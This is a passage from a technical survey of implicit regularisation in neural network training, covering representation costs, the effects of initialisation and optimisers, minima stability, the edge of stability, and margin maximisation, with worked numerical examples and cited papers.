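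Adding the biases to the penalty removes the tie. A neuron then costs |w|√(v² + b²) after rescaling. Since its kink is at ξ = −b/v, this equals the size of the slope change multiplied by √(1 + ξ²). Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, prove that the representation cost becomes

∫ √(1 + x²) |f″(x)| dx

if the network also has a free linear connection from input to output. They also prove that exactly one function through the data minimises it.

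For the four points, the candidates now have different costs.

| Function between x = 1 and x = 2 | Value at x = 1.5 | Cost without biases | Cost with biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kink, at 1.5 | 0 | 2 | 3.606 |
| Parabola | 0.25 | 2 | 3.620 |
| Two kinks, at 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 3.650 |

The single kink has the smallest penalty because √(1 + x²) curves upwards. All the candidates have the same total bend, and the data fix its average position at 1.5. Spreading the bend out around that position adds more to the penalty at the far end than it removes at the near end.

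The preference is slight here, about 1% between the first and last rows, and it depends on where the data lie. If we subtract 1.5 from every input, the single kink moves to zero and its penalty is 2, while the two-kink function has a penalty of 2.24, a difference of 12%. Far from zero, the weight is nearly a straight line, so the difference almost disappears.

Boursier and Flammarion show that the function that fits the data with the smallest norm of weights and biases also has the fewest kinks, as long as the data never bend the same way for six or more points in a row. That condition holds for many datasets generated by a function with a few straight pieces, but it can fail for data from a parabola, and they give a counterexample for such a case. In their experiment with 200 neurons, penalising the biases led to a function with two kinks, the minimum for the data, while leaving the biases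 out of the penalty led to scattered kinks and a nearly smooth stretch. They add that the benefit of sparsity for predictions remains unclear, since most bounds on test error depend on the size of the weights and not the number of neurons.

### Many input dimensions

With d inputs, the penalty adds up how sharply f bends across every hyperplane. Ongie, Willett and colleagues (2019) express this in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* using a Radon transform and a Laplace operator raised to the power (d + 1)/2, much as Jin and Montúfar later did for a fixed first layer. When every layer is trained, the penalty depends on the integral of the result's absolute value rather than of a weighted square. For d = 1 this is again ∫|f″(x)|dx.

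Sufficiently smooth functions therefore always have a finite cost, but the smoothness needed to guarantee this grows with the input dimension d. The theorem requires more than d + 1 derivatives with finite integrals. This is a very strong requirement for a function of a thousand pixel values, although functions that vary along only a few directions can have a low cost without meeting it.

### Deep networks and composition

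Heiss, Teichmann and Wutte (2021) extend the characterisation to deep networks in *How Infinitely Wide Neural Networks Can Benefit from Multi-task Learning*. They divide a deep network into stacks, each with one wide layer of ReLU neurons followed by a linear layer. The output of each stack passes through a simple fixed function, which may be the identity, and becomes the input of the next.

The sum of squared weights for the whole network is the sum over its stacks. Suppose we decide in advance which function hⱼ each stack should compute. The weights of one stack then have no effect on the cost of another, so each can use its own cheapest weights, at a cost Pⱼ(hⱼ). The only remaining choice is how to divide the work between the stacks. Leaving out the fixed functions between them, the regulariser for K stacks is

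P(f) = min [P₁(h₁) + P₂(h₂) + … + P_K(h_K)],

where the minimum runs over all ways of writing f as a composition, meaning that applying h₁, then h₂ and so on up to h_K gives f.

Each Pⱼ has the same form as the regulariser of the infinite generalised additive model, but with |φₛ″(r)|√(1 + r²) in place of the weighted square of φₛ″(r). Here φₛ″(r) is the bending along direction s. Boursier and Flammarion found the same weight, √(1 + r²), for penalised biases, and it disappears if the biases are not penalised.

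Heiss and colleagues prove that, once the wide layers have enough neurons, every network with the lowest penalised loss computes a function that minimises L(f) + λP(f). They also prove that optimal networks can come arbitrarily close to every such minimiser. About one neuron per training point for each output of the stack is enough. Rahul Parhi and Robert Nowak independently derived a regulariser similar to P for deep networks, using Radon transforms and a slightly different penalty on the weights.

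Composition can reduce the size of the weights needed to represent a complicated function. Let T be a tent that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 0.5 and returns to 0 at x = 1. Its slope changes by 4, from 2 to −2. Applying T twice gives two peaks, slopes of ±4 and a total slope change of 24. Applying it three times gives four peaks and a total slope change of 112. To represent any of these functions, a network with one hidden layer needs half the sum of its squared weights, excluding biases, to be at least the total slope change. A network with three stacks can compute T in each of them, so it needs at most 12 for the four-peaked function, compared with 112 for one hidden layer.

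*Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* (Huang, Rosasco and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for functions built from pieces that each have only a few inputs. If the product of the norms of a deep network's layers has a fixed limit, the achievable accuracy depends on how many inputs each piece has, not on the total number of inputs.

This generality makes P hard to evaluate. We can find ∫|f″(x)|dx from the graph of f, but to find P(f) we would have to search through every way of composing f from other functions, which is itself a difficult optimisation problem. A function that looks complicated can have a small P because there is a short way to compose it that isn't visible in its graph. The theorem translates the problem from weights into functions, but the description it gives is much less explicit than "a cubic spline" or "the fewest kinks".

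### Features that several tasks share

The regulariser does explain one thing that kernel descriptions can't. Suppose a network has several outputs, each for a different task, and they all share the same hidden neurons. If one task already uses a neuron, a second task adds less to the penalty by using that neuron too than by using a new one.

This effect appears with a single hidden layer. The bends that the outputs make at a given place form a list of numbers, and the regulariser penalises the Euclidean length of that list. Heiss and colleagues give an example with three outputs. Changing the bends from (0, 100, 100) to (1, 100, 100) adds only about 0.0035 to the length, but changing them from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 0) adds 1. The penalty for bending an output is therefore smaller where the others already bend. With a squared penalty, both changes would add 1. The total would split into a separate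 sum for each output, so training the tasks together would give the same functions as training them apart. This happens with the random first layer and in the usual kernel limits of fully trained networks.

To prove that the tasks interact, Heiss and colleagues use two tasks with two inputs, x₁ and x₂. Task A has six data points, and the answer to each is x₂. Task B has four, such as (1, 2) with answer 1 and (2, 4) with answer 2, all on the line x₂ = 2x₁. These four points don't determine whether the answer depends on x₁, on x₂ or on both. With a vanishing penalty, a network that learns only task B computes (x₁ + 2x₂)/5. If it learns both tasks, it computes x₂/2 for task B, because it already uses x₂ for task A and reusing it adds little to the penalty.

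Learning the tasks together doesn't necessarily improve the predictions. Heiss and colleagues say that a model "cannot benefit" from learning tasks together if removing the other tasks' data never changes what it learns. Their example shows only that removing the data does change what the network learns. If the true rule for task B is x₁, which also fits all four points, the right answer at (1, 0) is 1. The network trained on task B alone gives 0.2, and the one trained on both tasks gives 0. Learning tasks together helps when they depend on the same features.

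In a deep network, the tasks share every stack except the last, so they share features much more elaborate than the direction of a kink. The composed regulariser accounts for this sharing automatically, because each shared hⱼ appears only once in the sum.

### Very deep networks and rank

Although P is hard to interpret at any particular depth, it becomes simpler as the depth grows. The easiest case is a linear network, which multiplies its input by one matrix after another. If each matrix is a single number and the L numbers have a positive product σ, their sum of squares is smallest when they all have the same absolute value, and it is then Lσ^(2/L). *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (Ledent, Alves and Lei, 2025) extends this to matrices of any size. The smallest sum of squared weights with which L layers can compute a given matrix is L times the sum of σᵢ^(2/L), where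 the σᵢ are the matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches space along perpendicular directions. This minimum, divided by L, depends on depth as follows.

| Number of layers | σ = 0.01 | σ = 1 | σ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 1 | 1.1 |

In a very deep network, every direction with a nonzero stretch adds about 1 per layer to the penalty, whether the stretch is large or small. The penalty per layer therefore approaches the number of such directions, which is the rank of the matrix.

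Jacot (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks*, proves a similar result for networks with ReLU and related activations. Rank can reasonably be defined in more than one way for a nonlinear function. The Jacobian rank is the largest number of independent directions in which the output can move when the input changes slightly. The bottleneck rank is the smallest k for which the input can be reduced to k numbers that are enough to compute the output. Jacot shows that the representation cost per layer lies between these two ranks in the limit of infinite depth.

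The upper limit comes from an explicit construction. Some layers compress the input into k numbers, others compute the output from them, and the layers in between pass the k numbers along unchanged, each adding k to the sum of squared weights. In a deep enough network, nearly all layers are of this last kind. For the lower limit, Jacot applies the linear result to the network's derivative at each point, since this is a product of L matrices. For many functions the two ranks are equal, but a function from the plane to itself can have Jacobian rank 1 and bottleneck rank 2. Jacot conjectures that the limit always equals the bottleneck rank.

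A preference for low rank can produce a function whose rank is too low. A rank-1 function can fit any finite dataset with distinct inputs by projecting the inputs onto a line where no two coincide, then passing a curve through the outputs. The global minimum for a fixed dataset therefore has rank close to 1 if the network is deep enough, even if the true function has rank 4. More data make a rank-1 fit harder, because the curve becomes steep when it has to pass through every output. Jacot argues that the minimum has the true rank within a range of depths that grows with the amount of data.

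In one experiment, Jacot trained a 13-layer network on 500 examples from a function of rank 4 with 50 inputs and 50 outputs. The middle layers did carry about four dimensions. Another experiment concerned the regions into which a network divides the plane when it sorts points into four classes. If the function has rank 1, the classes lie along a line, so three regions can never meet at one point. Two-layer networks had such points, while nine-layer networks had none, and weight decay made little difference.

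However, Jacot never saw gradient descent reach a solution with too low a rank, even in very deep networks. By the theorem, the global minimum does have too low a rank when the network is deep enough, so Jacot suggests that training probably stops at one of the many local minima. If so, the networks predicted better because training didn't solve the equivalent problem.

### Does training reach the global minimum?

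All the regularisers above describe global minima of the loss with explicit weight decay, which ordinary training may not reach. Without weight decay, the loss doesn't penalise large weights, so we need a proof that gradient descent tends towards small ones anyway. With weight decay, the loss has many local minima, and training can end in one that isn't global. Heiss and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover only optimal networks and leave the comparison with gradient-trained ones to later work.

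*Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization* (Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues, 2025) studies how easily a network with one hidden layer can reach the global minimum under weight decay. Each neuron is active on some of the training inputs and outputs zero on the rest. An optimal network needs at most n + 1 neurons for n training points, but they must have the right activity patterns. If the network is wide enough for its random starting weights to include nearly every possible pattern, most starting regions contain a global minimum.

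The number of patterns grows quickly with the number of coordinates, though. If we count the sign of the output weight as part of the pattern, 20 training points allow 80 patterns when each point has two coordinates, and more than a million when each has ten.

This width is sometimes necessary as well as sufficient. If the training inputs are mutually perpendicular, a neuron's pattern never changes during gradient flow, so the right patterns must be present from the start. Boursier and colleagues show that the chance of reaching a global minimum is then at most m/2^(n*), where m is the number of neurons and n* is the number of positive or negative answers, whichever is larger. For 100 training points with 50 answers of each sign and a million neurons, the chance is less than one in a billion. The bound holds for any small enough penalty and any size of starting weights, as long as the weights'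 directions are random.

The bound doesn't determine how much larger than necessary the weights are. Boursier and colleagues believe the norm could be only slightly above the minimum and the network might still generalise well, but they leave this open. An approximate version of the equivalent problem would be enough for many purposes, but no general theorem supplies one so far.

In another of their examples, training finds the function with the fewest neuron directions rather than the one with the smallest norm. The training labels follow a linear rule that a single neuron can reproduce on the training inputs, but neurons pointing in two different directions can fit the same data with smaller weights. When the starting weights and the penalty are small enough, gradient flow almost always ends with all the active neurons pointing the same way, however wide the network is.

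### A case where the theorem covers training

For classification, Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, connect training itself to a representation cost without any weight decay. They consider gradient flow on the logistic loss, or any other loss with an exponential tail, for a network with one hidden layer. As with linear classifiers, the weights grow without limit and only their direction matters in the end. The limiting classifier solves

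maximise the smallest yᵢf(xᵢ) subject to ‖f‖ ≤ 1,

where the norm, called the variation norm, is essentially the representation cost with penalised biases. If training adjusts only the output layer, the limit has the same form, but with a kernel norm that corresponds to a squared penalty. In their experiments with 1,000 ReLU neurons and two inputs, training both layers gave class boundaries made of straight segments, while training only the output layer gave smooth ones.

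This statement is stronger than those about weight decay because it identifies a global solution that a non-convex training process reaches, but it holds only under several conditions.

- The network has infinitely many neurons, and their starting directions cover every possibility. Neurons that all start out identical would stay identical.
- The direction of the weights has to converge. Chizat and Bach assume this and leave the proof open.
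- The activation function must be differentiable, which excludes ReLU but allows its square. They have a version for ReLU with an unlimited supply of data, but it needs an assumption that they call arguably too strong.
- The theorem gives no rate, so we don't know how many neurons or how much training time the result needs.

### When training stops short of fitting the data

For regression, training may not even reach an interpolating solution, let alone the one with the smallest weight norm. Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, prove this for a family of datasets with only three points. One example is (−0.9, 1), (0, 0.1) and (0.9, 1), which form a V that two ReLU neurons can fit exactly. But if the starting weights are small enough, gradient flow converges to a network whose predictions at these points match the least-squares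 line, which is flat at 0.7. The theorem holds for any width, and how small the starting weights must be depends only on the data, so adding neurons doesn't help.

The trouble begins while the weights are tiny and the network's output is close to zero. The errors then nearly equal the targets, and every neuron with a positive output weight turns towards the same direction. Neurons turn much faster than they grow, so by the time their output matters, these neurons are all active on all three inputs and together compute a single linear function. Training then finds the best line. Bending this line into a V would require a neuron active on only some of the inputs, but near this solution a small new neuron with a negative output weight would only raise the loss, so none develops.

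Earlier theorems had shown that infinitely wide networks reach a global minimum of the training loss. The two results are compatible, because those theorems assume a differentiable activation function or infinite data, and here those assumptions determine whether the network fits three points.

A network that doesn't fit its training data exactly sometimes predicts better. *Simplicity bias and optimization threshold in two-layer ReLU networks* (2024) describes a linear data model in which, above a certain number of training examples, the network converges to the least-squares linear fit even when it has far more neurons than examples. If the true rule is linear and the labels are noisy, a network that fits every training example exactly must also fit the noise, so the least-squares fit will usually predict better.

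## How do the starting weights, the step size and the optimiser change the problem?

The size of the starting weights can determine whether a ReLU network fits three data points arranged in a V. When training does fit the data, the starting weights, the step size and the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into updates) all affect which solution it reaches. The problem that training implicitly solves therefore depends on the whole training set-up, so two people who train the same architecture on the same data may be solving different problems.

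### A linear model built from squared weights

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, found the exact effect of the starting weights in a diagonal linear network, a two-layer linear network whose hidden units each connect to only one input. Its prediction is β·x, as in linear regression, but the coefficients are

βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ²,

and training adjusts the weights uᵢ and vᵢ. They all start at the same value α, so β starts at zero. The model can compute every linear function and no others, so any difference from ordinary regression comes from the way it builds its coefficients.

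Let gᵢ be the derivative of the loss with respect to βᵢ. By the chain rule, gradient flow changes uᵢ at the rate −2gᵢuᵢ and vᵢ at the rate 2gᵢvᵢ, so the weights grow or shrink exponentially. If sᵢ is minus the integral of gᵢ over the training so far, then uᵢ = αe^(2sᵢ), vᵢ = αe^(−2sᵢ) and

βᵢ = α²(e^(4sᵢ) − e^(−4sᵢ)) = 2α² sinh(4sᵢ).

As in linear regression, g is always a combination of the training inputs, so s is too. In linear regression, this makes the coefficients a combination of the inputs. Here, the vector with entries arcsinh(βᵢ/2α²) is a combination of the inputs instead, because each entry equals 4sᵢ.

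Now suppose that the trained β minimises some regulariser Q among all interpolating solutions. Then no change to β that preserves the fit can lower Q. The gradient of Q must be perpendicular to all such changes, which makes it a combination of the inputs. We can satisfy this by setting ∂Q/∂βᵢ = arcsinh(βᵢ/2α²), and integrating gives

Q(β) = Σᵢ [βᵢ arcsinh(βᵢ/2α²) − √(βᵢ² + 4α⁴) + 2α²].

Since Q is strictly convex, the condition on its gradient is also sufficient, so if training reaches an interpolating solution, that solution is the one with the smallest Q.

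When α is large, in what is called the kernel regime, Q is nearly proportional to Σβᵢ², and training finds the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm. When α is tiny, Q is nearly proportional to Σ|βᵢ|, which favours solutions with many coefficients at zero. Woodworth and colleagues call this the rich limit. The table gives the coefficients after training on a single data point with y = 5, for two choices of x.

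| Starting value α | x = (1, 2) | x = (1, 1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of large α | (1, 2) | (2.26, 2.49) |
| 1 | (0.92, 2.04) | (2.23, 2.52) |
| 0.1 | (0.16, 2.42) | (1.76, 2.95) |
| 0.01 | (0.02, 2.49) | (1.30, 3.36) |
| Limit of small α | (0, 2.5) | (0, 4.55) |

For x = (1, 2), α = 0.01 is practically at the limit. For x = (1, 1.1), the two inputs are almost equally useful, and with the same α the first coefficient is still more than a third of the second. To bring it below 1% of the second, α would have to be about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. Woodworth and colleagues prove that α may have to be exponentially small in general, which could explain why experimenters have had trouble reaching the rich limit. Tiny starting weights also slow training, because the gradient is zero when all the weights are zero.

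The rich limit can need far fewer examples than the kernel regime if the true rule uses few inputs. When only r of the d inputs matter, the number of examples needed to predict well is proportional to r log d in the rich limit and to d in the kernel regime. The rich limit doesn't have this advantage if every input matters about equally.

In linear regression, training finds the interpolating weights closest to where it started. Woodworth and colleagues show that this is not generally true for the diagonal network, although the closest weights give the same coefficients as training in both limits of α. For x = (1, 1.1) and α = 0.01, the closest interpolating weights have coefficients of about (0.01, 4.54), whereas gradient flow reaches (1.30, 3.36).

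### Uneven starts, depth and width

The starting weights can also differ from one input to another. If the weights for input i start at αcᵢ, the large-α regulariser becomes Σβᵢ²/cᵢ². Doubling the starting weights for the first input changes the kernel solution for x = (1, 2) from (1, 2) to (2.5, 1.25), while the small-α limit stays at (0, 2.5). Similarly, in shallow ReLU networks, the random draw of the first layer affects the regulariser when that layer is fixed, but not the representation cost.

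With D layers instead of two, each coefficient is a difference of Dth powers. The two limits stay the same, but for D ≥ 3 the starting weights no longer have to be exponentially small to approach the rich limit. By contrast, the effect of explicit weight decay changes with depth, because in a diagonal network it penalises Σ|βᵢ|^(2/D). So in this model, at least for squared loss, the representation cost is the right regulariser for gradient flow from tiny weights only when D = 2.

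Woodworth and colleagues find that width also affects the outcome. For a model that multiplies two matrices of width k, the outcome depends on σ√k, where σ is the size of the initial output, so a wide model can be in the kernel regime even if its output starts close to zero. They prove this for data matrices that commute, meaning that their product is the same in either order.

In classification, the starting weights lose their influence if training continues forever, as they do for linear classifiers. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) notes that a diagonal network then reaches the rich bias from any starting scale, but the classifier may still be in the kernel regime when training stops.

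### Mirror flow

The derivation of Q uses a more general mechanism. Under ordinary gradient flow, w changes at the rate −∇L(w). Under mirror flow, the quantity that changes at this rate is the gradient of a strictly convex function R, called the potential:

d/dt ∇R(w) = −∇L(w).

In a linear model, ∇L is a linear combination of the inputs, so ∇R(w) changes only within their span. If ∇R(w) starts at zero, the interpolating solution that training reaches has the smallest R, by the argument used for Q. For R = ½‖w‖², mirror flow is gradient flow and the solution has the least norm. From another starting point w₀, training reaches the interpolating solution that minimises the Bregman divergence R(w) − R(w₀) − ∇R(w₀)·(w − w₀), which generalises squared distance.

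So if gradient flow on a model's weights produces mirror flow on its linear coefficients, we can read off the regulariser. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models*, give a condition under which this happens. Let θ be the weights and w = G(θ) the coefficients. Gradient flow always moves θ along a combination of the gradients ∇Gᵢ, in proportions that depend on the loss. The parametrisation G is commuting if moving a certain amount along ∇Gᵢ and then a certain amount along ∇Gⱼ leads to the same place as making the two moves in the opposite order. For smooth G this is equivalent to

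∇²Gⱼ ∇Gᵢ = ∇²Gᵢ ∇Gⱼ for every i and j.

When the order of the moves makes no difference, θ depends only on the total movement along each ∇Gᵢ, which is the integral of −∂L/∂wᵢ. Li and colleagues prove that, under mild technical conditions, these totals equal ∇R(w) for some convex R, so w follows mirror flow. R depends on G and the starting weights but not on the data or the loss. In the diagonal network, each coefficient has its own two weights, so the moves don't interfere and their order makes no difference.

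The condition fails when coefficients share weights. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and its coefficients are a², ab and b², the entries of the matrix (a, b)ᵀ(a, b). Starting at (1, 0), moving along the gradient of a² until a doubles gives (2, 0). Moving next along the gradient of ab, which is (b, a), for a time log 2 gives (2.5, 1.5). The same moves in the opposite order give (1.25, 0.75) and then (2.5, 0.75). The final weights therefore depend on the order of the moves as well as on the total time spent moving along each gradient.

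Li and colleagues prove that no potential can describe gradient flow on such matrix factorisations for all starting points and losses if the loss may change during training. They also show that, for commuting models with quadratic coefficients and under mild conditions on the starting weights, training converges to a minimiser of any convex loss that has one, whereas Woodworth and colleagues had to assume convergence. Conversely, every mirror flow is gradient flow for some commuting parametrisation. In principle, a programmer can therefore give a linear model a particular convex regulariser by changing how the weights determine the coefficients.

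### How the optimiser sets the norm

We can also keep the model fixed and change the update. Gunasekar and colleagues studied steepest descent, which chooses each step to lower the loss as fast as possible for its length, measured by a chosen norm. The Euclidean norm gives gradient descent. The sum of absolute values gives coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient. The largest absolute value gives sign descent, which changes every weight by the same amount, up or down depending on the sign of its gradient.

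For the data point x = (1, 2), the three methods start at zero and give the following results.

| Optimiser | Weights for y = 5, squared loss | Limiting direction for label +1, exponential loss |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent | (0, 2.5) | (0, 1) |
| Gradient descent | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Sign descent | (1.67, 1.67) | (1, 1) |

In classification, the new input (3, −2) falls in the negative class under coordinate descent and gradient descent but in the positive class under sign descent.

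Each method in the table finds the regression solution that is smallest in its own norm, but steepest descent doesn't always do this. Gunasekar and colleagues tested it on two data points, using a norm between the sum of absolute values and the Euclidean norm, and found that the endpoint depended on the step size. Even as the step size approached zero, the endpoint wasn't the solution of least norm. For classification with an exponential loss, however, they proved that steepest descent maximises the margin measured in its own norm, for any separable data, any starting point and any small enough step size.

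Adam, a popular optimiser, divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. When the gradient changes slowly, this ratio is close to 1 or −1, so Adam behaves much like sign descent. A natural guess is therefore that Adam is biased towards maximising the margin in the largest-weight norm in linear classification.

The guess needs proof, because the limiting direction of a similar-looking optimiser, AdaGrad, can depend on the starting weights and the step size. AdaGrad divides each coordinate of the gradient by the square root of the sum of that coordinate's past squares. Gunasekar and colleagues prove that these sums remain finite even with an exponential loss, so the first few gradients permanently affect the scaling.

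### Where gradient descent can settle

Most of the regularisers so far apply to training with infinitely small steps. With a finite step size η, gradient descent can't settle at every minimum. Near a minimum where the loss has curvature S in some direction, each step multiplies the remaining distance in that direction by 1 − ηS. If S is larger than 2/η, this factor is below −1, and the weights jump back and forth across the minimum, farther each time, until they leave the region around it.

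In linear regression, all interpolating solutions have the same curvature, so the step size can't favour one over another. In a network, the curvature differs between solutions. For example, a model with two weights that predicts abx and is fit to the single point x = 1, y = 2 has a minimum wherever ab = 2, and the curvature there is a² + b². With a step size of η = 0.2, the curvature limit, 2/η, is 10. Gradient descent can settle at (a, b) = (2, 1), where the curvature is 5, but not at (4, 0.5), where it is 16.25.

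Both minima compute the same function, 2x, so in this model the limit restricts only the weights. Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry (2021), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability*, showed that in a shallow ReLU network it restricts the function as well. For a network with one input and a loss equal to half the mean squared error, they prove that every way of computing an interpolating function f has a curvature of at least

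1 + 2∫|f″(x)| g(x) dx.

Since the curvature can't exceed 2/η at a minimum where training settles, f must satisfy

∫|f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − ½.

The weight g depends only on the training inputs. It is usually largest near the middle of the data and zero beyond the outermost points, so the step size does not limit bending there.

The function that is zero up to x = 1.5 and then rises with slope 2 fits the earlier points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3). Its integral is 0.56, so gradient descent can settle on it only if the step size η is at most 0.94. Adding a triangular bump of height 1 between x = 1.25 and x = 1.75 leaves the fit unchanged but raises the integral to 3.9, so η then has to be 0.23 or less.

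The integral of |f″| also appears in the representation cost, but here it arises without weight decay and regardless of the starting weights. However, the theorem gives an upper limit rather than a minimisation problem. Training may find any interpolating function below that limit, which becomes very loose as η shrinks. The theorem also assumes that no kink lies exactly on a training point, although very smooth solutions tend to have kinks there. A second theorem allows such kinks but adds a term that is small only if the network has few more neurons than it needs.

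In one experiment, Mulayoff and colleagues trained a network until it was close to a minimum and then tripled the step size. The loss jumped, and training moved to a different minimum, where the network computed a smoother function.

Nacson, Mulayoff and colleagues (2023) extended the limit to networks with many inputs, with the same right-hand side, in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks*. They also found a function that shallow networks can approximate as closely as we like, but for any fixed step size, the minima become unstable as the approximation improves. A network with two hidden layers can compute this function exactly at a stable minimum. Shallow networks can approximate any continuous function, but gradient descent with a fixed step size therefore can't reach all of these approximations.

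### A modified loss

A limit on where training can settle reveals little about how it gets there. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, describe the path by finding a different loss whose gradient flow stays closer to the actual steps. Starting from weights θ, one step of size h on a loss E leads to θ − h∇E. Gradient flow for a time h leads to

θ − h∇E + (h²/2)H∇E + smaller terms,

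where H is the matrix of second derivatives of E. The extra term arises because the gradient changes along the way. Since the gradient of ‖∇E‖² is 2H∇E, we can cancel this term by following gradient flow on

E + (h/4)‖∇E‖².

The error per step then falls from order h² to order h³. Gradient descent therefore behaves approximately as if the loss contained a penalty on steep slopes, and larger steps make this penalty stronger.

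The penalty is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so the modified loss has the same global minima as the original. But the path changes, and in an overparameterised model a different path can lead to a different minimum. In the two-weight model, where r = ab − 2 is the current error, gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, while each step of gradient descent multiplies it by exactly 1 − h²r². The modified flow shrinks it at the matching rate, hr². Starting from (2, −1), gradient flow ends at (2, 1), while gradient descent ends at about (1.85, 1.08) with h = 0.1 and about (1.60, 1.25) with h = 0.2. In this example, the larger step size leads to a minimum where the weights are smaller and the loss is less curved.

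Barrett and Dherin also added the penalty explicitly when training an image classifier, and its test accuracy improved. This is evidence that penalising steep slopes can help, but it doesn't establish how much of the benefit of large steps in ordinary training comes from the implicit penalty. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) uses the penalty as a known answer to test a method for measuring implicit regularisers. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) applies the same kind of calculation to training on random batches, and *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) applies it to Adam.

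The calculation assumes steps small enough for the higher-order terms to be negligible. Barrett and Dherin believed that many of the step sizes people use fall within this range. Later work found that full-batch training, which computes each gradient from all the examples, usually moves out of this range.

### Training at the edge of stability

As a network trains, the largest curvature of its loss tends to rise until it reaches 2/η, where η is the step size. Gradient descent on a quadratic loss would diverge above this value. A network's weights do start to oscillate, and its loss rises for a while, but then the curvature falls back and training continues. Much of training takes place in this state, called the edge of stability.

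Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, describe the average path through these oscillations. Suppose the weights swing around an average position w, so that at some moment they are at w + zu, where u is the direction of largest curvature S. The gradient there is

∇L(w) + zSu + ½z²∇S(w) + smaller terms.

The term zSu pushes the weights back across the valley and averages to zero, since the swings go both ways. The next term contains z², which is positive on both sides, so it doesn't cancel. On average, the weights follow

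dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)],

where σ² is the average of z². The oscillation itself lowers the curvature.

There is no need to compute the individual swings to find σ². The curvature stays near 2/η, so its average rate of change must be zero, and only one value of σ² achieves this:

σ² = −2 ∇S·∇L / ‖∇S‖².

The resulting equation, called the central flow, is gradient flow without the part that would raise the curvature S above 2/η. The step size therefore sets both the speed of training and, through the limit 2/η, the region of weights in which the average path must stay. If S never reaches the limit, the central flow is the same as gradient flow. A more general version covers several oscillating directions at once.

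Cohen and colleagues derived the equation by informal reasoning and tested it by running it alongside real training from the same starting weights. They used six architectures, including convolutional networks and transformers, on a subset of CIFAR-10 and a synthetic sorting task. In one typical run, a vision transformer trained with η = 0.01 reached the limit of 200 after about 2,900 steps. After that, gradient flow drifted away from the real weights, while the central flow stayed close to them and also predicted the size of the oscillations and the smoothed loss curve. The central flow's outputs generally matched those of the real network across the experiments. The modified loss of Barrett and Dherin was only slightly more accurate than gradient flow before the edge of stability and failed once training reached it.

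The match gets worse as the step size grows, and with ReLU or other activation functions that have kinks. It is also often worse for cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, than for squared error. The networks were small because the central flow takes a lot of computation. The theory doesn't cover momentum or random batches, which most practical training uses. Cohen and colleagues point to evidence that random batches lower the curvature even more strongly, but it isn't clear that training with them oscillates around any single smooth path.

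They also derive a central flow for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. RMSProp gives each weight its own effective step size, and once these have settled, they solve an explicit convex problem. Writing pᵢ for the inverse of the step size for weight i, the problem is to

minimise Σᵢ pᵢ + (1/η²) Σᵢ (∂L/∂wᵢ)²/pᵢ

subject to the steps being small enough for stability. The sum of the pᵢ favours large steps. The other sum is the speed at which the loss falls, so minimising it slows training down, an effect that fades as η grows. As with gradient descent, the oscillations also steer the weights towards regions of lower curvature, where RMSProp can take larger steps. When Cohen and colleagues switched off this steering in the central flow, the loss fell more slowly.

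This hidden optimisation problem differs from the others because its solution is a set of step sizes at one moment of training, not a trained network. The central flow doesn't use the fact that the loss comes from a neural network, so it applies to many architectures, but we can't yet translate the limit on curvature into a description of the learned function. A theorem by Mulayoff and colleagues provides part of that translation for shallow ReLU networks. Nobody has found one for transformers, and Cohen and colleagues make no claim about how the curvature penalty affects predictions on new data.

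## What is proved for deep networks trained to classify?

The most general theorem about where gradient training ends applies to classification. When a linear classifier can separate the training data, gradient descent turns its weights towards the maximum-margin direction from any starting point. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) proves a weaker result for nonlinear networks of any depth and width. Their weights approach a direction that satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin, but other directions, including some very close by, may have a larger margin.

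### The theorem

A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies its output by c^D, for some fixed D. A ReLU network with D fully connected or convolutional layers and no biases is homogeneous, because each layer contributes one factor of c. Biases generally break this property, and so do skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

Write θ for the weights and f(x) for the output, whose sign is the predicted class. The score of training example i is uᵢ = yᵢf(xᵢ), which is positive when the network classifies the example correctly. Scores alone can't measure how well a network separates the data, since multiplying the weights of a three-layer network by 10 multiplies every score by 1,000 without changing a single prediction. The margin therefore divides by the size of the weights:

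margin = (smallest uᵢ) / ‖θ‖^D.

Suppose gradient flow on the logistic loss brings the total training loss below log 2. A single misclassified example would contribute at least log 2, so the network now classifies all of them correctly. From then on, the loss tends to zero, the weights grow without limit, and their direction converges to that of a KKT point of the problem

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to uᵢ ≥ 1 for every i.

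Solving this problem is the same as maximising the margin. In a direction with margin γ, the smallest score reaches 1 when the weights have length γ^(−1/D), so the direction with the largest margin needs the shortest weights.

The theorem doesn't require a wide network or small starting weights. It doesn't prove that the loss will ever fall below log 2, so that has to be proved by another theorem or observed during training.

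### Why the margin grows

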